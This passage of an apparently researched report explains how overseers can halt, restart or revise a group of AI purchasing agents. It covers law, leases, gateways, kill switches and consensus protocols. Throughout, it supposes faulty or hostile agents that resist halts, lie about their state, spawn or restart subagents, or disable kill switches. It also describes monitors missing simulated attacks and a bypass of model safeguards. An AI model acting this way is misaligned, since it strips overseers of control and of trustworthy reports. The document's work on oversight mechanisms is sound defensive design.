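However, an owner can break a contract, or keep to its wording and defeat its purpose. Perez compares this to a lawsuit between Epic Games and Apple. A US court ordered Apple to let app developers link to outside payment options. Apple permitted the links but charged a commission on purchases made through them, limited where they could appear and added a warning screen. The court found that Apple had designed the screen to discourage users, and held the company in contempt. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding, and the Supreme Court has agreed to consider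 whether violating the spirit of an order is enough for contempt. The purchasing contract should therefore define a halt by its effects, such as no further payments, orders or messages to suppliers, and the firm should be able to check those effects itself.

If all the owners run their agents with one hosting provider, they can give it a standing instruction to suspend the whole group when any named overseer sends a properly signed order. No owner can then block the halt by refusing. But the provider could halt the group by mistake or block a halt by failing to act, so the firm still needs another way to halt the group, such as freezing the bank account.

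Courts have used central operators in a similar way. In the 2014 *Google Spain* case, the EU's Court of Justice required search engines to remove certain links from the results of searches for a person's name. One operator could then restrict access to material on many websites, but it also had to weigh privacy against the public's interest in each case. A hosting provider is poorly placed to judge whether a purchasing group is dangerous, so it should check only that a halt order is genuine.

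If the agents don't share a host, the firm can still cut off their access to what belongs to it, such as its bank account and email addresses, even if it doesn't know who owns them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stopped an intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 before it knew where they came from. Cutting off access protects the firm but does not halt the group, which might go on buying for other customers.

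A public authority can bind owners who have not signed any agreement, but how quickly it can act depends on its powers. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor must first ask a court for an order. The Environmental Protection Agency can issue its own order, for up to sixty days, when a lawsuit would be impracticable. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground a type of aircraft immediately, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, before anyone had established the cause of two crashes.

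Even that order came days after the second crash, whereas the purchasing agents could empty an account overnight. Public powers are better suited to large harms that continue for some time. Perez proposes an emergency power to order a stop at the infrastructure layer, including cloud hosts, and a duty to maintain a working stop mechanism at each point where an agentic system could be halted. Both would help when owners refuse to cooperate, but neither has been tested in a real emergency involving AI agents.

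### When overseers give different orders

If one overseer orders a halt and another tells the group to carry on, the members should halt. The international standard for emergency stops on machinery likewise requires the stop function to override every other function.

Conflicting revisions have no such safe answer. Suppose the head of purchasing orders the group to buy only from certified suppliers, while the head of finance tells it to buy from the cheapest. If each member obeys the latest order it received, the group may split, because the orders can reach members in different sequences. The firm can rank its overseers in advance or require two signatures. Until the overseers settle the dispute, the group keeps its present objective, or pauses if they disagree about whether that objective is dangerous.

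The firm can borrow a rule for restarts from industrial maintenance. Each worker who enters a machine puts a personal padlock on its power switch, and nobody can start the machine until every padlock is off. Similarly, each halt order could stand until the person who gave it lifts it. This would give each overseer a veto over restarting, so the firm needs a procedure for lifting the order of someone who has left or is unreachable. The firm should not be able to lift a public authority's order, although it may challenge the order in court.

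One person's attempt to stop a system can also undo another's. In July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold the train without its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

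The purchasing firm could make the same mistake with less serious consequences. If the head of purchasing has told the payments agent to return deposits, and the head of finance freezes the bank account before it finishes, the remaining refunds will fail. Everyone who may order a halt therefore needs the same list of closing actions and needs to know which actions are still under way.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

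In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two AI models from all users after the US government ordered it to suspend access for some of them. One, Claude Fable 5, had been public since June 9. The other, Claude Mythos 5, was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. They were the same model, but Fable 5 had classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. On June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. As Perez recounts, Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

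The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set by statute. Access returned in stages, ending with a worldwide release on July 1, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the bypass.

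A halt can stop a group of agents without disrupting other work only if the controls that carry it out apply to that group alone. If the purchasing firm's agents share a bank account with the payroll department, freezing their payments also freezes salaries, so the group needs its own account. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert told IT Brew that companies should divide agents into small groups and give each agent workload its own identity, so that they can revoke one workload's access without affecting the others.

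The withdrawal also shows that a group can lose members on the orders of someone who doesn't know it exists. If all seven purchasing agents had run on Fable 5, they would all have stopped on June 12, perhaps with payments half-finished. If only two had, the other five could have carried on, but because two of those five might be faulty, they would have been too few to vote safely on a revision. If the compliance checker is among the lost members, the overseer should halt the rest.

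US authorities have more experience ending such halts in aviation. The order grounding the 737 MAX set no date for the aircraft's return. The regulator lifted it only after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. When a firm halts a group of agents, it could similarly write down what evidence would justify restarting the group.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

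To find out what happens in practice, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, which contained 1,480 incidents in its May 2026 version. He used 80 of them to develop his coding rules, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently code the remaining 1,400. After he excluded cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 incidents remained.

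The coders recorded whether a technical cutoff, a company's decision, a cutoff by a platform or cloud provider, a court order or a government order had stopped the system. In about 80% of the incidents, nothing had stopped it. Stops were more common among more autonomous systems. Where a stop would have been possible, the coders also judged what was missing: mostly the legal authority to intervene for informational, economic and societal harms, such as deepfakes and fraud, and mostly a technical means of stopping for physical harms and agentic systems. The purchasing agents are agentic and could cause economic harm, so both the authority and the means to stop them may well be missing.

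The 80% figure does not measure how often attempts to stop AI systems fail. A stop that works early enough may never be reported, and many harms, such as a biased risk score, occur before anyone could intervene. The findings about agentic incidents are also based on fewer cases, because those incidents were rare in the database.

The coding adds further uncertainty. Claude and Codex agreed in 80% of cases about what had stopped the system (Cohen's kappa 0.46) and in 60% about whether a stop would have been feasible (kappa 0.32). These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 63% and 41%. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here for the stops that occurred. Even so, the judgements about feasibility are much less reliable, and the findings about what was missing depend on them.

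Perez decided the hard cases himself. He resolved disagreements between the two models by rules that he fixed after reviewing disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents, but before applying the rules to the whole set. Others can therefore inspect the procedure, but it cannot reveal an error that both models made, and models with similar training may well share some errors.

### The law in October 2026

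Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding duties about stopping. None fully set out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve afterwards or when the system may resume.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving someone outside the group the power to order a halt. Under Article 14(4)(e), the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. Article 26(5) adds that a company using such a system must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk. These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment moved them to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. The purchasing group would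 probably not count as high-risk anyway, since that category mainly covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure.

The US Congress has passed no general law on stopping AI systems. Executive Order 14,409, from June 2026, discusses the risks of agentic AI but gives nobody the power to halt a running system. State laws require reports, assessments or disclosures. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it.

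The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), introduced in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026, would let the federal government order AI companies to halt their systems. It applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users and suspend individual accounts. The government would have no switch of its own, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

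The Secretary of Homeland Security could give such an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, such as interference with a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system. On a literal reading, that would include a purchasing agent built on a covered system keeping another agent running against the overseer's order. The definition excludes structured testing, so it is unclear whether it would cover the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test.

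The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to court within 60 days, but the request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Disobeying the order could cost up to $20 million a day. If the secretary used the power to suspend particular accounts, an order could affect one purchasing group instead of all the model's users. Halting a group that ran on models from several developers would probably take several orders.

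The later Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would leave the switch with the developers. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to speed it through on September 16 by unanimous consent, a procedure that any senator can veto. Rand Paul blocked it, objecting that so broad a requirement might cover search engines and medical software. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported a day before the attempt that senators expected none of the AI bills before Congress to advance.

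| Measure | Groups of agents | Who may order a halt | Who may allow a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | No mention | The person overseeing the system can interrupt it | No rule |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | No mention | The Secretary of Homeland Security; the company carries it out | No rule, though the secretary or a court may reverse the order |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate bill) | None in Kennedy's description | The developer | None in Kennedy's description |

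The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) refers to autonomous "agentic" systems. But the House bill it announces would regulate the company behind a model, and it contains no rule for agents that several companies run together. For now, those companies have to agree among themselves who may halt the group and who may restart it.

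## How a halt reaches every member

Suppose that at 2 a.m. the payments agent reports a change in a supplier's bank details, and the overseer on duty decides to halt the purchasing group. Up to two of the seven agents may be helping the fraudster. The halt therefore has to work through systems that the agents use but do not control, such as the firm's login service, its network and the software that passes their requests to the bank. The procedure has seven steps:

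1. *Authenticate the order.* The firm's control system checks the overseer's digital signature, together with a time and a serial number that prevent anyone from reusing an old order.
2. *Stop new work.* The control system closes the queue of staff requests, suspends scheduled jobs and turns off any software that restarts crashed agents.
3. *Withdraw permissions.* It blocks the agents' access to the bank, suppliers, the network and the models they run on.
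4. *Deal with actions already under way.* The firm's staff finish, cancel or reverse each one.
5. *Find and stop subagents.*
6. *Confirm that nothing is running.*
7. *Preserve the record*, so that investigators can see what happened and the group can resume if the halt was only a pause.

The order of the steps matters. If the firm looked for subagents before stopping new work, members could start new subagents as fast as it found the old ones. If it began reversing payments before withdrawing permissions, a faulty member could keep making payments.

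### Asking members to stop and cutting them off

A message telling the members to stop works only on members that read it and obey. Even a well-behaved language-model agent may lose the instruction, because the software around it compresses long conversations and can drop a constraint. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of this in interim advice on AI agents dated August 20, 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). Its main recommendation on halting, quoted in Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, is that an organisation "should always be able to 'pull the plug'" immediately. The NCSC added that, besides ending the agent's own process, the organisation may also have to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model.

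A firm can cut an agent off at four points, and each leaves something running.

| Where the firm blocks the agent | What the block stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | New logins to the bank, email and ordering system | Sessions that the agent has already opened |
| Network | All traffic between the agent and other systems | Programs on the agent's own machine |
| Tools | Chosen actions, such as new payments | Anything the agent can do without those tools |
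| Model access | The agent's next decision | Scripts it has already started; agents that can reach another model |

None of the four blocks recalls an instruction that has already reached the bank.

The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials with the shortest workable lifetime. It also suggests a proxy, a program that adds the password to each request so that the agent never holds it. Blocking the proxy then stops even an agent that has copied everything it can see.

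Blocking tools is the most precise option. If every request to the bank passes through a gateway, the gateway can refuse new payments and still allow cancellations. An agent with another route to the bank escapes this control, so the earlier audit has to cover every route.

How a firm cuts off its agents' access to a model depends on where the model runs. At the most restrictive of the NCSC's four levels of network control, the model is hosted on site and there is no external access. If the firm cut its internet connection there, the agents could still use the model and local systems, so the firm would also need an off switch on the model server.

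The control system must be out of the agents' reach. IT Brew raises the possibility that an agent able to escape its limits could also turn off a kill switch. The NCSC warns that agents might exploit weaknesses in technical controls, and recommends several layers of isolation. For the purchasing group, the firm could block both the gateway and the bank login, using administrator accounts that no member can open.

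Asking members to stop is still worthwhile, because a member may know about half-finished work that appears in no log. The firm should block each member before asking, so that a member that refuses can withhold information but can't prolong the group's purchasing.

### Permissions that expire

All these blocks need someone to send an order that gets through. A *lease*, a permission to act that expires unless it is renewed, ends without an order. A renewal service outside the group extends each member's lease every few seconds, and it halts the group by no longer renewing the leases. The members don't have to receive, agree to or do anything. Gray and Cheriton used the same idea in *Leases* (1989) for computers that keep local copies of shared files. If one of those computers crashed, the file server could wait for that computer's lease to expire rather than for an answer.

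The gateway has to check the lease, since a hostile member would ignore an expiry date that it checked itself. With a lease of length L, a clock error of at most ε and an uninterruptible action of length A, the longest time from the last renewal to the end of the last action is

T = L + ε + A.

Take a 60-second lease, a 1-second clock error and a bank transfer that takes 30 seconds and cannot be interrupted:

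- At 0 seconds, the service renews the payments agent's lease. The overseer's order arrives a moment later, and the service makes no more renewals.
- At 60 seconds, the lease should end, but the gateway's clock is a second slow.
- Just before 61 seconds, the payments agent starts a transfer, which the gateway still accepts.
- At 91 seconds, the transfer finishes.

The firm can shorten this to 61 seconds by having the gateway refuse any action that might outlast the lease. If the service renews every 20 seconds, a working member always has at least about 40 seconds left on its lease, so it can still start a 30-second transfer at any time.

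Subagents can lengthen the delay. If the payments agent could issue leases, it could give a subagent a new 60-second lease just before its own expired. The subagent could then start a transfer just before 122 seconds and finish it at 152. A second layer of subagents would add another 61 seconds. To prevent this, only the renewal service should issue leases, and a subagent's lease should end no later than the lease of the member that started it.

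A lot of money can leave an account in 91 seconds, so a lease should also carry a spending limit. If each renewal lets the payments agent spend up to £2,000 before the next, the agent can spend at most £2,000 after the last renewal.

The drawback of leases is that the group also halts if the renewal service fails. A longer lease gives the service more time to recover but makes every halt slower, as the table shows for renewals every 20 seconds.

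| Lease | Longest time to stop | Outage the group can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 91 seconds | About 40 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 331 seconds | About 4 minutes 40 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 631 seconds | About 9 minutes 40 seconds |

A single renewal service also has both kinds of veto. It can force a halt by crashing, and it can block one by continuing to renew leases after being ordered to stop. The firm can remove both vetoes by running three renewal servers and making a lease valid only when two of them sign it. If each server is down 0.1% of the time, a single server is unavailable for nearly nine hours a year, while two of the three are down together for only about a minute and a half. This estimate holds only if the servers fail independently, and a bad software update could take down all three.

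Leases do not help if the overseer's order never reaches the renewal servers, because the servers will keep renewing them. A person on site can then unplug the servers, which needs no password. The firm can also require the overseer to approve renewals once a day, so that the group stops within a day if nobody is supervising it.

A proposal for computer chips works in much the same way. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should run only with a valid "operating license". Withholding the licence would take away an AI system's computing power, wherever the owner had put the system. The think tank said versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

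### Payments and orders already under way

A halt may catch the payments agent in the middle of a transfer. As Gulf News points out, the business then has to check whether the transfer is pending, completed or still possible to stop. Other systems may still be processing the agent's earlier instructions even if the dashboard shows no activity.

The firm can make this check much easier by giving every payment a unique reference and recording it before sending the instruction. After a halt, staff look up each reference with the bank. If the bank has no record of it, they can send the payment again or drop it. If they are still unsure, they can safely resend it under the same reference, provided the bank treats a repeated reference as the same payment.

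The firm should also stop members in order, first blocking the agents that commit money (the payments agent, the ordering agent and the negotiator) and stopping the compliance checker last. Leases alone do not guarantee this order because they expire at slightly different times. If leases are renewed every 20 seconds, the checker's might expire up to about 20 seconds before the ordering agent's. The gateway can prevent unchecked purchases by accepting an order only while both the checker and the ordering agent hold valid leases.

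Some completed actions need reversing. Garcia-Molina and Salem's *Sagas* (1987), a paper on long database transactions, gives a method. The designer divides a long job into steps T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and writes a compensating action C₁, C₂, C₃ for each. If the job stops after the third step, the system runs

T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁.

The three steps of a purchase might be setting aside the budget, placing the order and paying the deposit. The firm compensates by reclaiming the deposit, then cancelling the order, then releasing the budget. It works backwards because later steps depend on earlier ones. If it cancelled the order first, the supplier would have little reason to discuss the deposit.

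Compensation rarely restores the original situation. The supplier may keep a cancellation fee, and nobody can unsend an email. Past some point, such as when the goods are already on a lorry, it is better to finish the job. The firm should mark that point in advance for each kind of purchase, because an overseer will not have time to read the contracts during a halt. The accountancy body ICAEW's *Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2* recommends building a way to reverse an agent's actions into the workflow and keeping backups on disconnected drives that the agent can't reach.

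A faulty member should not do the compensating, because an ordering agent under an attacker's control could cancel every order the firm has, including the good ones. Staff can do the work from the firm's own record of orders, or they can start a new agent, which also needs a lease and whose only permission is to cancel orders on a list the overseer has approved.

A halt should end in a *safe state*, which the firm has to define before it needs one. For the purchasing group, this might mean that no new commitments or payments leave the firm and that a named employee has the list of open orders. The firm can test its definition by asking what would happen if nobody did anything for a week. If the factory would run out of a chemical it needs for cooling, the safe state has to include a way for staff to order that chemical by phone.

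### Finding the subagents

If the firm forcibly stops the supplier searcher, the searcher's five subagents may keep running. Linux can hold a process and everything it starts in a control group, and recent versions of the kernel can kill the whole group at once. If the firm runs each member in its own control group, it can stop the member and all its subagents on that machine without knowing how many there are.

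The firm needs a register of subagents running on other machines. It can provide the tool for starting subagents only through the gateway, which would give each one its own identity and lease and add it to a list that no member can edit. An unregistered subagent would have no access to the bank or the ordering system, though it might still use the open internet unless the network blocks it.

Stopped agents can also come back. A-Team Insight notes that a service running in several cloud regions may redirect traffic away from a region that an operator has disabled, and that copies may restart elsewhere. Step 2 therefore turns off restarts before anyone stops an agent.

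### Knowing that the work has finished

Once the leases have run out, no member can start anything through the gateway, whatever it reports. But the closing work still has to finish. In an ordinary pause, the firm may let trusted members do that work themselves, in which case it needs to know when they are done.

A group has finished only when every member is idle *and* no message is in transit, so asking each member whether it is idle is not enough. Suppose the ordering agent truthfully reports that it is idle. The payments agent then sends it a question, becomes idle and truthfully reports that too. Both agents have now reported that they are idle, but the question will set the ordering agent working again when it arrives.

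Dijkstra and Scholten's *Termination Detection for Diffusing Computations* (1980) shows how to detect when work that starts from one agent and spreads by messages has stopped everywhere. Every message must be acknowledged, and each agent counts the messages it has sent that are still unacknowledged. The sender whose message first gives an idle agent work becomes that agent's *parent*. The agent acknowledges every other message immediately, but it acknowledges that first message only when it is idle and its own count is zero.

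With the coordinator, the ordering agent and the payments agent, it works like this:

1. The coordinator tells the ordering agent to cancel the open orders. The coordinator's count is 1, and it is the ordering agent's parent.
2. The ordering agent finds an order with a deposit and tells the payments agent to reclaim it. The ordering agent's count is 1, and it is the payments agent's parent.
3. The ordering agent finishes its cancellations. It is idle, but its count is still 1, so it sends the coordinator nothing.
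4. The payments agent asks the ordering agent for an invoice number. The ordering agent already has a parent, so it acknowledges the question at once. It then sends the number, which the payments agent acknowledges at once too.
5. The payments agent reclaims the deposit. It is idle with a count of 0, so it acknowledges the ordering agent's message from step 2.
6. The ordering agent's count falls to 0. It acknowledges the coordinator's message from step 1.
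7. The coordinator's count falls to 0. If it is idle, the work is finished.

Delaying acknowledgements keeps the coordinator's count from reaching zero while any agent still has work to do. A chain of parents connects each such agent to the coordinator, and every parent in the chain waits for an acknowledgement from the agent below it.

The method assumes that every agent follows the rules, that no agent crashes and that no message is lost. A payments agent that acknowledges early can make the coordinator announce a finish while money is still moving. If it never acknowledges, the coordinator waits forever, so one silent member can veto the announcement. A hostile coordinator can make false announcements. The counts also omit work that a member started on its own or sent by a route outside the system.

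The firm can reduce these risks by replacing the coordinator with its own control system and having the gateway count the messages. It also needs a deadline for the closing work, and the halt should never wait for the announcement. If the work has not finished by the deadline, staff end the remaining processes and check the bank statement themselves.

### Recording a consistent state

The firm needs a record of what each member was doing so that investigators can work out what happened or the group can resume. It cannot get this record by asking the members one after another, because things change between answers.

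Suppose three agents share a £10,000 budget. The coordinator has £5,000, the ordering agent £3,000 and the payments agent £2,000. The firm first asks the ordering agent how much it has and writes down £3,000. The ordering agent then returns £1,000 to the coordinator. The firm asks the coordinator next and writes down £6,000. With the payments agent's £2,000, the recorded total is £11,000, which the group has never had.

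Chandy and Lamport's *Distributed Snapshots* (1985) describes how to avoid this without stopping the system. One agent records its state and immediately sends a *marker*, a special message, to every other agent. An agent that receives its first marker records its state at once and sends markers to all the others. After recording its state, each agent also records as in transit any message it receives from another agent before that agent's marker arrives.

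| Event | What the snapshot records |
|---|---|
| The ordering agent sends £1,000 back to the coordinator | Nothing yet |
| Before the money arrives, the coordinator starts the snapshot and sends out two markers | Coordinator: £5,000 |
| The £1,000 reaches the coordinator | In transit from the ordering agent to the coordinator: £1,000 |
| The ordering agent receives the coordinator's marker and sends out two of its own | Ordering agent: £2,000; nothing in transit from the coordinator |
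| The payments agent receives the coordinator's marker and sends out two of its own | Payments agent: £2,000; nothing in transit from the coordinator |
| The remaining four markers arrive | Nothing else in transit |

The total is £5,000 + £2,000 + £2,000 + £1,000 = £10,000. In general, a snapshot may show a combination of states that never existed at any one moment, but the system could always have passed through that combination between the snapshot's start and its end, so it can resume from there. A snapshot can also confirm a halt. If it shows every agent idle and nothing in transit, the group has finished, because it will stay in that state until someone outside gives it work.

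The method needs messages between any two agents to arrive in the order they were sent. It also needs honest members, because an agent that never sends its markers prevents the snapshot from finishing, and one that lies about its state makes the record false. A hostile ordering agent that claimed to have £1,500 would be caught because the total would be £500 short, but no total would reveal that it had hidden an order to a supplier.

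When some members of a group may be faulty, a record that the members do not write is more dependable. The NCSC advises keeping agents' transcripts together with access logs, proxy activity and network traffic, and making the logs immutable where possible. The firm should compare the members' snapshot with the gateway's log and the bank's records, and trust the outside records where they differ. Staff have to save whatever they need from a member's working memory before ending its process, because a forced stop erases that memory.

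### What commercial kill switches cover

Several companies now sell kill switches for AI agents, but most information about them comes from the companies themselves. Salesforce's MuleSoft lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials an agent needs. Axios quotes the company's claim that the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it. According to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*, JetStream's switch withdraws one agent's access rights, can restore them later, and keeps a timestamped record of every action.

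CrowdStrike's switch, released in November 2026, does less so far than some coverage suggests. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* relays the company's statement that a defender can terminate an agent where it runs, stop it from launching again and cut off its network access. But EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the switch uses a gateway to block access to models, and that controls for endpoints (the computers where agents run), cloud systems, identities, apps and browsers were still in development. DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch* also lists endpoint termination as planned. An agent's scripts could therefore keep running after the agent loses access to the model.

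JetStream advertises that stopping one agent leaves all the others running. That is useful when one agent overspends, but in the purchasing group it could stop the compliance checker while the ordering agent keeps working. MuleSoft's account-wide halt would stop the whole group, but also any agents the company uses for other work. To halt only the purchasing group with either product, the firm would have to keep its own list of the seven members and their subagents, and deal with the unfinished payments itself. Gulf News notes that a company's control over its own agents does not extend to copies of the same model that other people run.

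A kill switch also depends on someone noticing the problem. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop, and proving afterwards what it did. Anthropic's tests of its own automated monitoring support his point. Axios reports that when 40 simulated attacks were run ten times each, the monitoring missed 20 of them in every trial and caught only eight in every trial. The attacks were designed to test the monitoring, so the figures do not show how often it would miss ordinary misbehaviour.

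To limit the delay between an alarm and a halt, OpenAI requires staff to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says it wants shutdowns for severe problems to become fully automatic. Thirty minutes is about twenty times the 91 seconds that the lease allows. A firm whose staff take that long to decide would gain little from a shorter lease, and more from letting a severe alarm suspend payments while they investigate.

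## How to change the objective without splitting the group

Suppose the head of purchasing announces that the group will buy only from suppliers with a current security certificate. Five of the seven agents adopt the rule. The negotiator is restarting when the announcement goes out and never receives it, and the ordering agent keeps to its old schedule. The negotiator signs a contract with the cheapest supplier, which has no certificate. The ordering agent places the first order, the compliance checker objects, and the payments agent withholds the deposit, which puts the firm in breach of the contract. The firm would have been better off if all seven agents had kept the old objective for another week.

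### Two-phase commit

Databases have the same problem. If a bank moves £500 from one computer's records to another's, either both computers must record the transfer or neither. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, describe the classic method, two-phase commit. In the purchasing group it would work like this:

1. The coordinator asks the other six members to prepare. A member that is willing saves the new rule, replies that it is prepared, and waits.
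2. If all six are prepared, the coordinator records the decision and tells them to switch. If any of them refuses or fails to reply in time, it tells them all to keep the old rule.

This prevents a lasting split, although members may still switch a few seconds apart. But every member has a blocking veto, because it can stop the change by refusing to prepare. The coordinator can also block the change by crashing after the others have prepared, which is worse because they cannot tell whether it decided to go ahead. Either switching or staying put might split the group, so they have to wait until someone repairs the coordinator.

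Gray and Lamport's protocol, Paxos Commit, removes the second weakness by spreading the coordinator's job over 2F + 1 computers, of which any F may fail. For seven participants and F = 2, this takes 36 messages instead of 20, a small increase for a modern network. Every participant still has to prepare, however, and one that fails can still cause the change to be dropped. Engineers call such a protocol "non-blocking" because the other participants always learn the outcome, but it can still give each participant a veto.

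Unanimity makes sense for a bank transfer, since half a transfer is worse than none. For a revision it is expensive. If each of the seven agents answers in time with probability 0.98, independently of the others, all seven answer with probability

0.98⁷ ≈ 87%,

so about one revision in eight fails even though nobody opposes it. At least five of the seven answer about 99.97% of the time, which means one failure in roughly 3,800 attempts. Even with two members permanently silent, a rule of five still succeeds at the first attempt 90% of the time.

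### Agreement by quorum

A *quorum* is a set of members large enough to decide for the whole group. The best-known quorum protocol is Paxos, which Gray and Lamport use as a building block. It needs only a majority to reach a decision, and it does so in numbered attempts called ballots. The numbers let members tell a current leader from one that has been replaced.

Suppose the coordinator leads ballot 1 and proposes the certificate rule. Four of the seven members accept it, so the rule is chosen, but the coordinator crashes before it can tell anyone. Another member then starts ballot 2. It asks the others what they have accepted, and those that answer promise to ignore ballot 1. The new leader needs four answers. Any four members include at least one that accepted the certificate rule, so the new leader learns of the rule and has to propose it again, even if it preferred a different one. If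 the old coordinator recovers and resumes ballot 1, it can no longer win a majority for anything else.

Paxos can stall, for example when two would-be leaders keep overriding each other with higher ballot numbers. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved, in a result Gray and Lamport cite, that if messages may take any length of time and even one member may fail, no deterministic protocol can both keep its members consistent and guarantee a decision. The firm should therefore set a deadline after which the overseer steps in.

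A more serious limit is that Paxos assumes members may crash but do not lie. If the new leader hears from only one member that accepted the certificate rule, and that member denies having accepted it, the group may split.

A group needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f liars, the same minimum as for the revision threshold. Agreement also takes at least f + 1 rounds of messages, as Anand and Pappas (2026) recount in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*. If not every member can talk to every other, the network must stay connected after the loss of any 2f members. Seven purchasing agents that all talk to each other can withstand at most two liars. If they talk only through the coordinator, losing that one agent disconnects them, so they cannot withstand even one liar.

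A faulty leader can also waste time. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) points out that each faulty leader wastes a round, and that a majority may accept a leader's mediocre proposal. If leadership rotates among the seven agents, two faulty ones can waste at most two rounds before a working member takes over.

The overseer can make this much easier by signing the new objective. A faulty member cannot forge the signature, so it can only withhold the objective or pass on an old one. The members then only have to identify the latest signed objective and switch to it.

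### Closing one epoch and opening the next

An *epoch* is a number attached to the current objective and raised by one at each revision. Suppose the purchasing group has been buying at the lowest price in epoch 4. The firm moves it to certified suppliers in epoch 5 as follows:

1. *Propose.* The overseer signs the new objective together with the number 5. The firm's control system sends it to each member directly.
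2. *Approve.* Each member loads the new objective and handles a few sample purchases, such as a cheap offer from an uncertified supplier. Once five members have passed, the revision goes ahead.
3. *Close epoch 4.* The gateways to the bank, the ordering system and email stop accepting new actions from epoch 4. Staff list whatever is half-finished.
4. *Open epoch 5.* When every gateway has confirmed that epoch 4 is closed, the control system gives the members that passed new permissions marked with a 5.
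5. *Refuse the old epoch.* The other two members hold only epoch 4 permissions, so the gateways turn down their requests until the firm updates or replaces them.

With this procedure, the negotiator in the opening example could not have signed its contract. Its request would have arrived with an epoch 4 permission, and the gateway would have rejected it with a notice that the objective had changed. That notice lets an agent that was just slow catch up. The gateway must read the epoch from the permission rather than from the agent's message, because a hostile agent could falsely claim epoch 5 in its message.

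The gap between steps 3 and 4 matters when there are several gateways. If the ordering system moved to epoch 5 while the bank was still in epoch 4, an agent with the new permission could place orders that nobody could pay for. Closing every gateway first prevents this and causes only a short delay. If the control system cannot reach a gateway, it can wait for members' leases there to expire.

No member has a veto under this procedure. Two silent members cannot block a change, because the other five are enough, and nobody can force a change without the overseer's signature. But if the payments agent is one of the two left behind, the group has a valid new objective and cannot pay for anything, so the firm needs a replacement ready for any role that only one agent fills. With a replacement, the firm can also go ahead when fewer than five pass, since the overseer does not need the members' consent.

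Going back to the old objective is another revision. The firm would number it epoch 6, even if its text were identical to that of epoch 4, because reusing the number 4 would make old permissions and messages valid again.

### Two models for the switch

*Stoppable Paxos* (Lamport, Malkhi and Zhou, 2008) describes a precise way to close an epoch. In its system, all the computers carry out the same numbered list of commands, and one kind of command stops the system. If that command takes position 213, nothing can ever take position 214 in that list. The stopping command also names the computers that will run the next list, which can continue the numbering from 214. In the purchasing group, the list would be the gateway's log of approved purchases, so every purchase would fall clearly before or after the revision.

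In an older method, a change decided at position i takes effect at position i + α, so work can continue in the meantime. Lamport and colleagues note that several further changes may be decided before the first takes effect. An overseer who announces a new rule "starting ten orders from now" could have the same problem.

Stopping is difficult because Paxos works on many positions at once for speed. A new leader may find that some members voted for a stop at position 213 and others for a purchase at position 214. If the votes for the purchase come from a later ballot than those for the stop, the stop cannot have succeeded, because the leader of that later ballot would have found it and proposed nothing after it. The new leader then disregards the stop. Otherwise, it completes the stop and drops the purchase.

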